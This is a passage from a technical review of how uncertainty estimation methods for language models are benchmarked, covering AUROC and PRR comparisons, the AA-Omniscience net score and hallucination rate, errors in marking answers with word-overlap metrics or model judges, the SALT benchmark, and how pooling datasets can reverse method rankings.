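- In the biographies CCP has the highest AUROC in English, Arabic and Russian, from 0.67 to 0.74, and ties with P(True) at 0.61 in Chinese.

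The biography results are weaker evidence about differences between languages than they seem, because the Russian, Chinese and Arabic texts each came from a different model. A drop from one language to another could therefore come from the model. Only one model, Jais, wrote in two languages, and on its texts CCP did slightly better in Arabic (0.73) than in English (0.68). The share of unsupported claims also ranged from 17% to 59%.

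Translation and summarization make the averaging problem worse. With Stable LM, sequence probability has a PRR of 0.50 on German translation under one quality measure, equal to the best method there. On summaries it scores −0.24 under one measure and −0.09 under the other, both worse than discarding outputs at random. Its mean of 0.12 describes neither task. The summaries are also an odd test. Under AlignScore, a model-based measure of whether two texts agree, they averaged only 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, while the translations averaged above 0.8. When nearly every output is bad, quality varies little, but PRR is scaled to the best possible ordering, so these small differences count as much in the mean as the large ones elsewhere.

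Answer length explains some of the disagreement between tasks. Vashurin and colleagues grouped all outputs by length and computed a PRR for each group. The PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.71 for answers of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210 characters. The degree matrix method barely changed (0.64 and 0.63), and SAR fell from 0.67 to 0.52. They advise using token probabilities for short answers, partly because these need so little compute, and sampling for long ones. This good advice was possible only because they covered many tasks and then broke the average down by length. Length itself may not be what matters, though, because the shortest answers must come largely from multiple choice and the longest from quite different tasks.

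The order of the methods may also depend on how capable the model is. P(True) was mostly no better than chance with the two small models, which Vashurin and colleagues think may be too small to detect gaps in their own knowledge. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) came second to semantic entropy. Stated confidence also did better with more capable models. When the model reasoned and answered first, then gave its confidence in a second message, the mean PRR was 0.13 for Stable LM's chat version, 0.31 for Mistral's and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. The best sampling method for GPT-4o-mini had 0.42, so the gap had almost closed. On MMLU, another form of stated confidence was well ahead (0.44 against 0.32). Models have improved a great deal since then, so the order may have changed.

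A smaller comparison runs into the same trouble with only four methods. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested stated confidence, sequence probability, agreement between samples, and the hybrid CoCoA on four question-answering datasets, and concluded that CoCoA was the most reliable overall. These are the AUROCs for the two leading methods:

| Method | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
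| Sequence probability | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.797 |
| CoCoA | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.790 |

CoCoA wins on two datasets, ties on one and loses on one, but the loss is much bigger than the wins, so sequence probability has the higher mean. CoCoA has the better average calibration, with a mean ECE of 0.118 against 0.144, which supports the overall verdict for a user who needs probabilities. For a user who only wants to rank answers, sequence probability is at least as good here and takes less compute. I would not put much weight on the difference in either direction, because the comparison uses a single small model and 310 to 500 questions per dataset.

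### What these collections mostly leave out

The designers of these benchmarks prefer questions with one correct answer because these are easy to mark. This excludes several situations in which an uncertainty score would be most useful.

Some questions have several valid answers, such as a request to name a desert animal. On its four question-answering datasets, LM-Polygraph compares the model's answer with a reference answer. Translations and summaries allow many good wordings, but that is different from a question having many good answers, and LM-Polygraph doesn't label which inputs leave the model a free choice. Vashurin and colleagues know that a model's probabilities mix relevant and irrelevant kinds of uncertainty, but their scores can't show how well a method handles this mixture.

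Underspecified questions are scarcer still, since designers often repair or delete them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its dataset of factual questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the question-writing program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. This is sensible for a test of knowledge, but the first version is closer to what a hurried law student would type, and a good system would ask which court or period the student meant. Hobelsberger and colleagues similarly removed from SQuAD 2.0 the unanswerable questions that its makers had added on purpose.

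Long answers get little attention. Reference answers in CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU average three to four tokens. The biographies, at up to 256 tokens, come closest to what people now request from a chatbot. Scoring each claim separately is the right approach for them, since about a fifth of the claims are unsupported. However, Vashurin and colleagues could test only six methods on the biographies. They had to leave out methods that compare sampled answers, including those they recommend for long outputs, because two biographies of the same person may not contain the same claims.

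Agents, which act over many steps and use tools, are almost entirely absent. In their survey of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues found that existing methods were built almost entirely for single questions and that work on agents hardly existed before 2024. Results on single questions don't necessarily carry over to agents. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, is 90% confident in each, and gets 90% of such steps right. If its errors are independent, all ten steps succeed in 35% of runs. If they always occur together, so that a run is either flawless or wrong throughout, all ten succeed in 90% of runs. The confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so a user can't tell from it which case applies. Lin and colleagues also examined real runs of up to 50 steps with four models and found that errors at different steps were linked.

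They also found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run could mask overconfidence that appeared late, which may be when a person should step in. For example, if an agent reports 70% confidence throughout, and the true success rate is 80% at early checkpoints and 60% at late ones, the combined figures look perfectly calibrated.

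### AA-Omniscience and the net score

Some benchmarks compare models instead of uncertainty estimation methods, and test what a model does when it is unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, launched with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The model has no search tool. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

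With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of replies in these four groups, Jackson and colleagues define

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

This improves on plain accuracy, which always rewards a guess. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so their net scores were about 0 and −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

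The net score has a blind spot of its own, because very different behaviour can produce the same value. The first two rows of this table are invented, and the others follow from figures that Artificial Analysis has published:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 40% | 5% | 35 | 8% |
| Bold model | 60% | 25% | 35 | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 43.4 | 63.6% |
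| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 43.4 | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | about 12% | 67 | about 57% |

The cautious model gives no correct answer to 60% of the questions, and 5 in every 60 of these are wrong answers, or 8%. The bold model gives no correct answer to 40%, and 25 in every 40 of these are wrong answers, or 62.5%. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are a real example. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the newer model showed more knowledge but also hallucinated more, and that the two effects cancelled out. In every 1,000 questions, it gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. Anthropic describes a similar change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, in which the newer model declines less often, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

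The last row of the table isn't comparable with the two above it, because the questions changed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores dropped even though the models hadn't changed. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on the new version. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57% (somewhere between 51% and 63%, because the published figures are rounded). Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A reader can't tell from the net score alone that when the leading model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

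But the hallucination rate can't replace the net score. It ignores right answers, so a model that declines everything gets a perfect 0%. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. The rate can also make a very good model look bad. A model that gets 95% of questions right, gets 4% wrong and declines 1% would have a rate of 80%.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. Under those weights the cautious model earns 8.6 points and the bold one 7.9, so they no longer tie. But a model that declined every question would earn 5 points, more than one that got 30% right and 70% wrong. Any single number has to weigh knowledge against caution, and how it does so is less obvious in the index than in the net score.

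Another problem with using the net score to measure how well a model knows its limits is that, as accuracy rises, the score shifts from measuring mostly caution to measuring mostly knowledge. If Fable 5.2 had given a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right, its net score would have been 79 − 21 = 58. Declining, together with some partly correct answers, added only nine points. For Claude 4.1 Opus, which led at launch with 36% right and a net score of 4.8, the same calculation gives −28, so declining added about 33 points.

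The net score is a good measure of usefulness for a user whom a wrong answer harms exactly as much as a right answer helps. For this user, the cautious model and the bold model are worth the same, so the score leaves out nothing that matters. More generally, if a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model's value per 100 questions is the number right minus *k* times the number wrong. At *k* = 1, both models are worth 35. At *k* = 3, which is still low for a lawyer who might cite a case that doesn't exist, the cautious model is worth 25 and the bold one −15. At *k* = 0.5, perhaps for someone collecting ideas to check later, the cautious model is worth 37.5 and the bold one 47.5.

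The cost also determines when a model ought to answer. If its chance of being right is *q*, answering pays on average when

$$q-k(1-q)>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

At *k* = 1 the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and at *k* = 3 only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The instruction "Only answer if you are confident" doesn't specify either threshold. A model that treats "confident" as 90% will decline many questions where answering would have raised its expected net score, even if its probability estimates are exactly right.

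Finally, the net score gives a declined question no value, which is right only if the user has no other way to get an answer. Suppose a search tool correctly answers every question the model declines, and the two invented models give no partly correct answers. The cautious model declines 55 questions in 100, and the combined system gets 95 right and 5 wrong. The bold model declines 15, and its system gets 75 right and 25 wrong. The actual gap would be smaller because real search tools make mistakes. Still, two models with the same net score can differ greatly in how much they help such a system.

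## Marking answers right or wrong

AUROC, PRR and the net score are all calculated from answers marked right or wrong. For free-text answers, a correctness function does the marking, and it makes mistakes. These mistakes are a practical example of Chen and colleagues' objection that correctness is hard to establish.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and recorded how each one decided which answers were right. Of these, 26 used a language model as judge, 19 measured overlap in wording, 14 required an exact or near-exact match, 11 measured similarity in meaning, and 6 used human marks. Some used more than one method. Only 14 of the 61 papers that automated the marking checked it against human marks.

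### One answer, several marks

The reference answer to the sotorasib question is "KRAS G12C". Suppose one model correctly replies, "Sotorasib is a cancer drug that works by blocking the protein variant KRAS G12C." Another wrongly replies, "KRAS G12D".

Exact match accepts only the reference answer, so it marks both replies wrong. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of reference words that appears in the reply in the same order, allowing gaps. Its usual version, F1, is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The correct reply has 14 words and matches both reference words, so it scores 4/16, or 0.25. The wrong reply has two words and matches one, so it scores 2/4, or 0.50. Any threshold that accepts the correct reply therefore also accepts the wrong one.

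| Correctness function | Long correct reply | "KRAS G12D" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| BLEU, threshold 0.5 | wrong | wrong |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | wrong | right |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | right | right |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | right | wrong |
| Careful human | right | wrong |

ROUGE-L recall measures what share of the reference appears in the answer, so it does not penalize extra words. BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words, fails on short texts. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that a widely used implementation returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the common datasets have one or two words, so even a perfect answer usually scores zero.

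Embedding similarity converts both texts to vectors and measures how close they are. It handles rewording better but still needs a threshold, and "G12C" and "G12D" would probably have similar vectors. A language model judge takes the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs whether the answer means the same as the reference. A good judge should mark both replies as the human does.

### What marking errors do to AUROC

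AUROC compares every answer marked wrong with every answer marked right. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens when some marks are false. Suppose first that the errors are random, meaning that they have nothing to do with the uncertainty score once the true correctness is fixed. There are four kinds of pair:

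- Both marks are true. The method orders the pair correctly with probability *A*, its true AUROC.
- Both answers are really right. The order is a coin flip.
- Both answers are really wrong. This is a coin flip too.
- Both marks are false. The method gets credit only when it orders the pair incorrectly, with probability 1 − *A*.

Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Weighting the four cases by how often they occur and simplifying gives

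$$A_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12=(a+b-1)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

Because the factor *a* + *b* − 1 is the same for every method, random errors pull every AUROC toward 0.5 but leave the expected order of the methods unchanged, as long as the factor is positive. The gaps between methods shrink, though, so chance is more likely to change the order in a small sample.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for the special case where half the answers are right and each mark flips with probability *p*. If the AUROC would be *A* with error-free marking, the measured AUROC is *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. With 10% of marks flipped, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.82, and one of 0.80 falls to 0.74.

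Marking errors do much more damage when the model is usually right, as a strong model is on an easy dataset. If the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a random 10% of marks are false, the function marks 90 correct answers and 90 incorrect ones as wrong. Half of the answers marked wrong are then correct, and an AUROC of 0.90 drops to about 0.70.

Marking errors that correlate with an uncertainty score can change which score ranks higher. For example, a test set might contain ten right and ten wrong answers, with half of each group short and half long. One uncertainty score measures only length, so its true AUROC is 0.50. A second score ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. If a word-overlap function marks the five long right answers wrong, five short answers are marked right and fifteen answers are marked wrong, ten of them long. The length score's AUROC rises to 0.83.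 The second score's AUROC falls to 0.70, because a third of its comparisons are now between two right answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a general formula for the distorted AUROC. In shorter notation than theirs, with *e<sub>R</sub>* and *e<sub>W</sub>* for the shares of false marks among the answers marked right and wrong, it is

$$A_{\text{dist}}=A_{\text{ok}}(1-e_R)(1-e_W)-A_{\text{flip}}\,e_Re_W+\tfrac12(e_R+e_W).$$

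*A*<sub>ok</sub> is the method's AUROC on the correctly marked answers, and *A*<sub>flip</sub> is its AUROC on the wrongly marked ones, computed with their true marks. If the two are equal and both error shares are *p*, this reduces to the random case. If a method ranks answers better in one group than in the other, it gains or loses relative to other methods.

However, the formula assumes "by symmetry" that a score is equally likely to rank a pair either way when one of its marks is true and the other false. In the twenty-answer example, this holds for the second score, and the formula gives the correct 0.70. For the length score it gives 0.67 instead of 0.83, because each of those pairs contains a short right answer and a long right answer, and the length score always ranks them in the order the marks imply. So the formula understates the distortion when marking errors depend directly on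 what the uncertainty score measures. Santilli and colleagues show, without this assumption, that a method's AUROC comes out too high if the function tends to pass the answers the method is confident about, and too low in the opposite case.

### Response length

Santilli and colleagues then looked for this effect in practice by having four small open models answer questions from four datasets, with each answer a brief but complete sentence. They scored the answers with eight uncertainty estimation methods and marked them with seven correctness functions. The ranking of the methods changed depending on which correctness function they used.

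To find out which functions to trust, they had four people mark each of 450 answers, 150 from each of three datasets. A prompted judge (Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters) and AlignScore agreed most closely with the human marks, followed by ROUGE-L recall. ROUGE-L F1 and one of the embedding measures depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied from dataset to dataset. At a bad threshold, a function gave nearly every answer the same mark.

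Answer length affects both the uncertainty score and the correctness mark. Sequence probability rates long answers as more uncertain, and some versions of entropy, including semantic entropy, use the same product of token probabilities. ROUGE-L F1 gives long answers lower marks because the extra words reduce the share of the answer that matches the reference. So when a model puts a correct answer in a full sentence, the uncertainty score goes up and the mark goes down, and the method is credited with detecting an error even though the answer is correct.

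The clearest evidence comes from two baselines that only count an answer's tokens or characters. They were competitive under the word-overlap and embedding functions but came last under AlignScore and the prompted judge. The rankings of sequence probability, its length-averaged version (perplexity) and the probes also changed a great deal between functions. Santilli and colleagues suspect that the choice of function inflated the ranking of sequence probability in a 2023 forerunner of the LM-Polygraph benchmark. The later version's results are less doubtful because it relies partly on AlignScore.

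The human check is limited because all 450 answers came from one Qwen model, and the judge belongs to the same family. The annotators also had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a faulty reference would have misled them as well.

### Choosing marks to suit a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues found a similar divide on CoQA and SQuAD, where judges ranked the uncertainty estimation methods one way and most word-overlap functions ranked them another. AlignScore agreed well with people in the length study, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked methods differently from all the other functions, at least with its default settings. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), AlignScore gave results similar to those of ROUGE-L and exact match, while a language model judge made one probe look more robust on unfamiliar data, especially on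 science questions and news summaries. A function that worked well in one study may therefore not work well in another.

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing a favorable evaluation setup. For each of 14 methods, including simple baselines, they picked the correctness function and settings that gave it the best results, then counted how often it ranked in the top three. As the reference, they used an average over several judges.

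| Method | In top three, averaged judges | In top three, most flattering function |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| TokenSAR (the token-weighting part of SAR) | 6.2% | 6.2% |

These gains are upper bounds, since picking the best of many noisy results always helps. The experiment shows what selective reporting could achieve but doesn't show that anyone has done it. The row for answer length also suggests that length isn't pure bias. Even with averaged judges, it reached the top three almost a third of the time, perhaps because models ramble when they don't know the answer.

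The simplest remedy that Ielanskyi and colleagues propose is to compute the AUROC separately with several judges, varying the model and the prompt, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, as large as many gaps between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten made little further difference. Averaging is cheap (all their judging cost about $40), but it can't remove a bias that the judges share.

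A second remedy is to use tasks that a program can check, such as code with unit tests or text that must satisfy stated constraints. On the constrained texts, only the largest judges with an adapted prompt ranked the methods in nearly the same order as exact checking did. Very different texts can satisfy the same constraints, and a judge that compares them with a single reference does not account for this.

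The third option is to do without marks. An uncertainty score should rise when a question has no answer, or when someone shuffles the words of the passage it refers to. These tests need no judges, but they don't show whether the score can be used to detect wrong answers to ordinary questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest summarizing results with Elo ratings, which are used in chess. One method beats another if it scores higher on a dataset. This may summarize the results better, but any problems with the marks carry over to the ratings.

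Using several judges also helps expose bad questions. One of the TriviaQA items on which the judges disagreed most asked what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its stored answer was "(Wild) at", which is missing the "c" in "cat".

### Checking the judge

Judges are now the most common choice for marking answers, so it makes sense to compare their marks with people's. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a typical audit. Two judges gave identical scores in 93 of 100 cases, and a manual check of 100 answers found less than 6% disagreement with the judge. Even if the errors were random, a 6% error rate could lower an AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.75 on a dataset where the model is right 90% of the time. The audit also doesn't show whether the errors fall mainly on answers that a method rates as uncertain.

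Ilia and Aziz tested this by collecting human marks for answers by four small models to 300 questions, some of them ambiguous, and computing the AUROC of seven uncertainty estimation methods under human and automated marks. On TriviaQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, stated confidence was the best method, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human marks. Correctness functions that agreed well with people lowered this by 0.11 on average, and those that agreed moderately lowered it by 0.22. The worst method had an AUROC of 0.69 under human marks, which fell by only 0.07 and 0.05 respectively.

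Ilia and Aziz stress that marking errors hurt the best methods most. Random errors would explain part of this, because they shrink every method's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion. But they can't explain all of the results, because they don't push an AUROC further from 0.5. For a Qwen model on the same dataset, the entropy of the sampled answers was the worst method under human marks, at 0.67, but gained 0.29 on average under the poorest marking functions. The exact size of that gain is unreliable, because there were only 100 answers and the functions may have marked very few of them right.

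A marking function's agreement with people only roughly predicted whether it would rank the uncertainty methods correctly, and even functions with similarly high agreement differed in how they ranked them. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend marking a sample by hand and computing every method's AUROC twice, once with the human marks and once with the function's. This takes little more work than an ordinary audit and directly tests whether the function changes the ranking. The test is still only as reliable as the human marks, and the two annotators agreed less on ambiguous questions (a kappa of 0.75, against 0.88 on TriviaQA).

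### When more datasets help

It is tempting to hope that marking errors cancel out over a large benchmark. Whether they do depends on their direction. On dataset *k*, the measured gap between two methods is

$$\hat D_k=D_k+b_k+\varepsilon_k,$$

where *D<sub>k</sub>* is the true gap, *b<sub>k</sub>* the bias from marking and *ε<sub>k</sub>* sampling noise. Averaging over many datasets shrinks the noise. It leaves the average bias where it was.

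In the twenty-answer example, the better score truly leads by 0.30 but appears to trail by 0.13. Averaging over forty datasets that all have short references and use the same word-overlap function would still give about −0.13, but with a narrower margin of error, so the false conclusion would look more certain. The length study is a real example. Its figures were averages over four datasets and four models, and the order of the methods still depended on the correctness function.

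Averaging over more datasets helps when their marking biases run in opposite directions. ROUGE-L F1 penalizes long answers, while ROUGE-L recall can favour them, because a model that lists several candidates is more likely to include the reference. If the marking favours a method by 0.10 on one dataset and disadvantages it by 0.06 on another, the bias in the average is 0.02. But a designer who hasn't measured the biases can't know whether they will offset each other. It is safer to include some tasks that can be marked exactly and to re-mark a few datasets with a different kind of marking function, since an apparent reversal of results between datasets may disappear when the answers are marked differently.

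### SALT: long answers without a judge

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid judges by asking only for long outputs that have exactly one correct form. Their benchmark, SALT, has six main tasks:

- multiplying matrices
- computing Kronecker products, a larger grid of pairwise products
- predicting the output of a Python function
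- deducing truth values from logical formulas
- writing the complement of a DNA sequence
- listing all words of one category in a passage, in order

A program generates the problems, so the supply is unlimited and models can't have memorized them. It also splits each answer into small units, such as one entry in a matrix, and larger ones, such as a row. A unit is right only if it matches the unit at the same position in the solution. The main tasks contain 54,797 small units, and each task counts equally in the average.

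Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Uncertainty scores ranked whole lines much better than single entries. Within an answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 on single entries, so the scores were little help in finding a wrong number in a matrix. Methods based on token probabilities did better than stated confidence at ranking and calibration.

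The best method for ranking was the sum of the log-probabilities, which orders units exactly as sequence probability does. The length study had cast doubt on that method because it favors short outputs. A biased judge can't explain the method's lead on SALT, which has no judge that could also favor short outputs. Length may still contribute to the lead, but that would be legitimate if longer numbers are harder to get right.

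Reasoning before answering made models more accurate and better calibrated, but their token probabilities became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Amit and colleagues report a 23.3% drop in AUROC in their main text but a median drop of about 5% for reasoning models in an appendix, so the decline is clearer than its size. One possible reason for the decline is that they used only the final answer's token probabilities. A model whose reasoning shows uncertainty may still give its final answer a high probability, whether or not that answer is right.

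SALT's marks are exact, but they depend on a choice to compare answers with solutions position by position. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence and then carries on perfectly, every later letter is out of position, and only about one in four will match by chance. The model may be confident about those letters for good reason, but the benchmark counts the mismatches as confident errors. When Amit and colleagues aligned answers with the solutions to allow for such slips, accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule because a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error, which is a good argument for matrices but a weaker one for lists of words. They acknowledge that position may contribute to the poor ranking of small units.

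The larger drawback is a lack of realism. People rarely ask a chatbot for something with only one acceptable wording, and SALT contains no disputed facts, vague requests or questions with several good answers. It also leaves out methods that compare sampled answers or read internal activations. Amit and colleagues checked whether methods ranked in the same order on other benchmarks. For AUROC measured on whole lines, the rank correlation with AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 0.68. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, was weak.

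## Combining datasets by pooling or averaging

Once every answer has a mark and an uncertainty score, a benchmark's designers have to combine the datasets. They can compute the metric on each dataset and take the mean, which gives a macro-average. Farquhar and colleagues did this with AUROC, and LM-Polygraph does it with PRR. Or they can put all the answers together and compute the metric once, which gives a pooled score. The choice matters because a method can score best on every dataset and still score worse than another method when the answers are pooled.

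### The pairs behind a pooled AUROC

When the answers come from several datasets, many of the pairs used to compute an AUROC match a wrong answer from one dataset with a right answer from another. A score can order such pairs correctly even if it reflects only which dataset each answer came from.

Suppose a benchmark has two datasets of 1,000 questions each, and a model gets 10% of the easy one wrong and 60% of the hard one. An uncertainty score gives 0 to every easy question and 1 to every hard question. Within each dataset all its values are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 on both. Pooling produces four kinds of pair:

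| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Number of pairs | AUROC on these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | easy | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | 0.5 |
| hard | hard | 600 × 400 = 240,000 | 0.5 |
| hard | easy | 600 × 900 = 540,000 | 1 |
| easy | hard | 100 × 400 = 40,000 | 0 |

The score receives credit for 45,000 + 120,000 + 540,000 = 705,000 of the 910,000 pairs, so its pooled AUROC is 0.77. That is close to the 0.79 that semantic entropy averaged in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, even though this score cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones within the same dataset.

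The same counting works for any number of datasets. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the share of all wrong answers that come from dataset *i*, and *r<sub>j</sub>* the share of all right answers that come from dataset *j*. Let *A<sub>ij</sub>* be the AUROC for wrong answers from *i* against right answers from *j*. A random pair combines these two datasets with probability *w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>j</sub>*, so

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_i\sum_j w_i r_j A_{ij}=\lambda A_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{cross}},\qquad \lambda=\sum_i w_i r_i.$$

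Here *λ* is the share of pairs whose two answers come from the same dataset. *A*<sub>within</sub> and *A*<sub>cross</sub> are the average AUROCs on same-dataset and cross-dataset pairs, weighted by the number of pairs. In the example, *λ* is 0.36, *A*<sub>within</sub> is 0.5 and *A*<sub>cross</sub> is 0.93. Kallus and Zhou (2019) published this decomposition for groups of people in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) presented it for general clusters of data in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*.

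The cross-dataset part grows quickly with the number of datasets. If *K* datasets have the same size and error rate, *λ* is 1/*K*, so with ten datasets 90% of the pairs are cross-dataset. The Brier score doesn't have this problem. As Sudjianto and Liu point out, it is a mean over single answers, so computing it on the pooled answers gives the same result as averaging the datasets' Brier scores weighted by size.

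The "datasets" in the formula can also be single questions, if the model attempts each question several times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) splits the pairs this way for scores that measure a model's certainty about its tokens as it reasons. One score had an AUROC of 0.583 on pairs of attempts at the same question and 0.801 on pairs from different questions, so it was quite good at finding hard questions but poor at finding the wrong attempts at a given question. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799, because on average 99% of the pairs involved different questions.

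*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) examines reports that a probe could predict from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether it would reach the right answer. Bulut rebuilt the most similar published experiment and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849 using the first four tokens. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, which is no better than chance. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers generated by DeepSeek-R1. The usual design has only one attempt per problem, so the pooled AUROC never compares two attempts at the same problem and can't distinguish information about the attempt from information about the problem.

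How much this matters depends on the claim. A score that only finds hard questions is useful to someone deciding which of a thousand different questions to check. It is not enough to support the self-knowledge claim, or for a program that has to choose among several attempts at one question. Reporting both figures takes little extra work once the attempts exist. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports both for generated programs and treats the gap between the two figures as the part that comes from ranking one problem against another.

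### Winning on every dataset and losing the pool

Cross-dataset pairs can also make a good method look bad. Suppose a model gets half the answers wrong on each of two datasets, and two methods give these uncertainty scores:

| | Dataset 1, right | Dataset 1, wrong | Dataset 2, right | Dataset 2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 for 80%, −1 for 20% | 0 | 1 for 80%, −1 for 20% |

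Method A separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly on each dataset, so its AUROC is 1.0 on both, while method B's is 0.8 on both. But method A's uncertainty scores are so much higher on dataset 2 that even the right answers there score higher than the wrong answers on dataset 1. A method could behave like this if its scores rise with answer length and one dataset has much longer answers.

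Let *q* be the share of answers from dataset 1. A random pair takes its wrong answer from dataset 1 and its right answer from dataset 2 with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and these are the only pairs that method A gets wrong. Its pooled AUROC is therefore

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=1-q(1-q).$$

With equal shares, method A's pooled score is 0.75. Method B treats both datasets alike, so its pooled score is 0.80 at any mix. Method B leads when *q*(1 − *q*) is above 0.2, which happens when each dataset's share is between about 28% and 72%. Outside that range method A leads, and it scores 0.91 with a 90/10 split. The macro-averages are 1.0 for method A and 0.8 for method B, regardless of the mix.

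Improving how a method ranks items within one group can lower its pooled AUROC. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) gives an example with six items in three groups and an overall AUROC of 8/9. Changing two scores to put one group in perfect order lowers the overall AUROC to 7/9, because those two items are then ranked less accurately against items in the other groups.

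The same lopsidedness occurs in real data. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset that records which criminal defendants went on to commit violent offences. The model's AUROC was similar for Black defendants (0.737) and white defendants (0.701), but these figures don't measure how it ranks defendants from different groups against each other. It rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as safer than white defendants who did in only 60% of pairs. With the groups swapped, it ranked 81% of pairs correctly.

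### The LM-Polygraph outputs under every mix

The example of methods A and B is a small case of a construction by Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* In November 2026 they also looked for such reversals in real uncertainty scores, using saved outputs that LM-Polygraph's developers released. The outputs contain 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B to questions from MMLU, CoQA, GSM8K and TriviaQA, each scored by 35 uncertainty methods, which makes 595 pairs of methods to compare.

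Movahhedrad and colleagues split the answers into a discovery half and a confirmation half, keeping all questions about the same CoQA passage in the same half. For each pair of methods, they calculated exactly whether any proportions of the four tasks could change the order of the pooled AUROCs. They also picked proportions that produced large reversals in the discovery half and tested the same proportions in the confirmation half.

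In the confirmation half, the order of the two methods depended on the mix for 422 of the 595 pairs. Most of these cases are unsurprising, since one method may be better on MMLU and the other on CoQA. But in 239 of the 595 pairs, one method had the higher AUROC on all four tasks, and in 66 of those 239 (28%), that method still lost under some mix.

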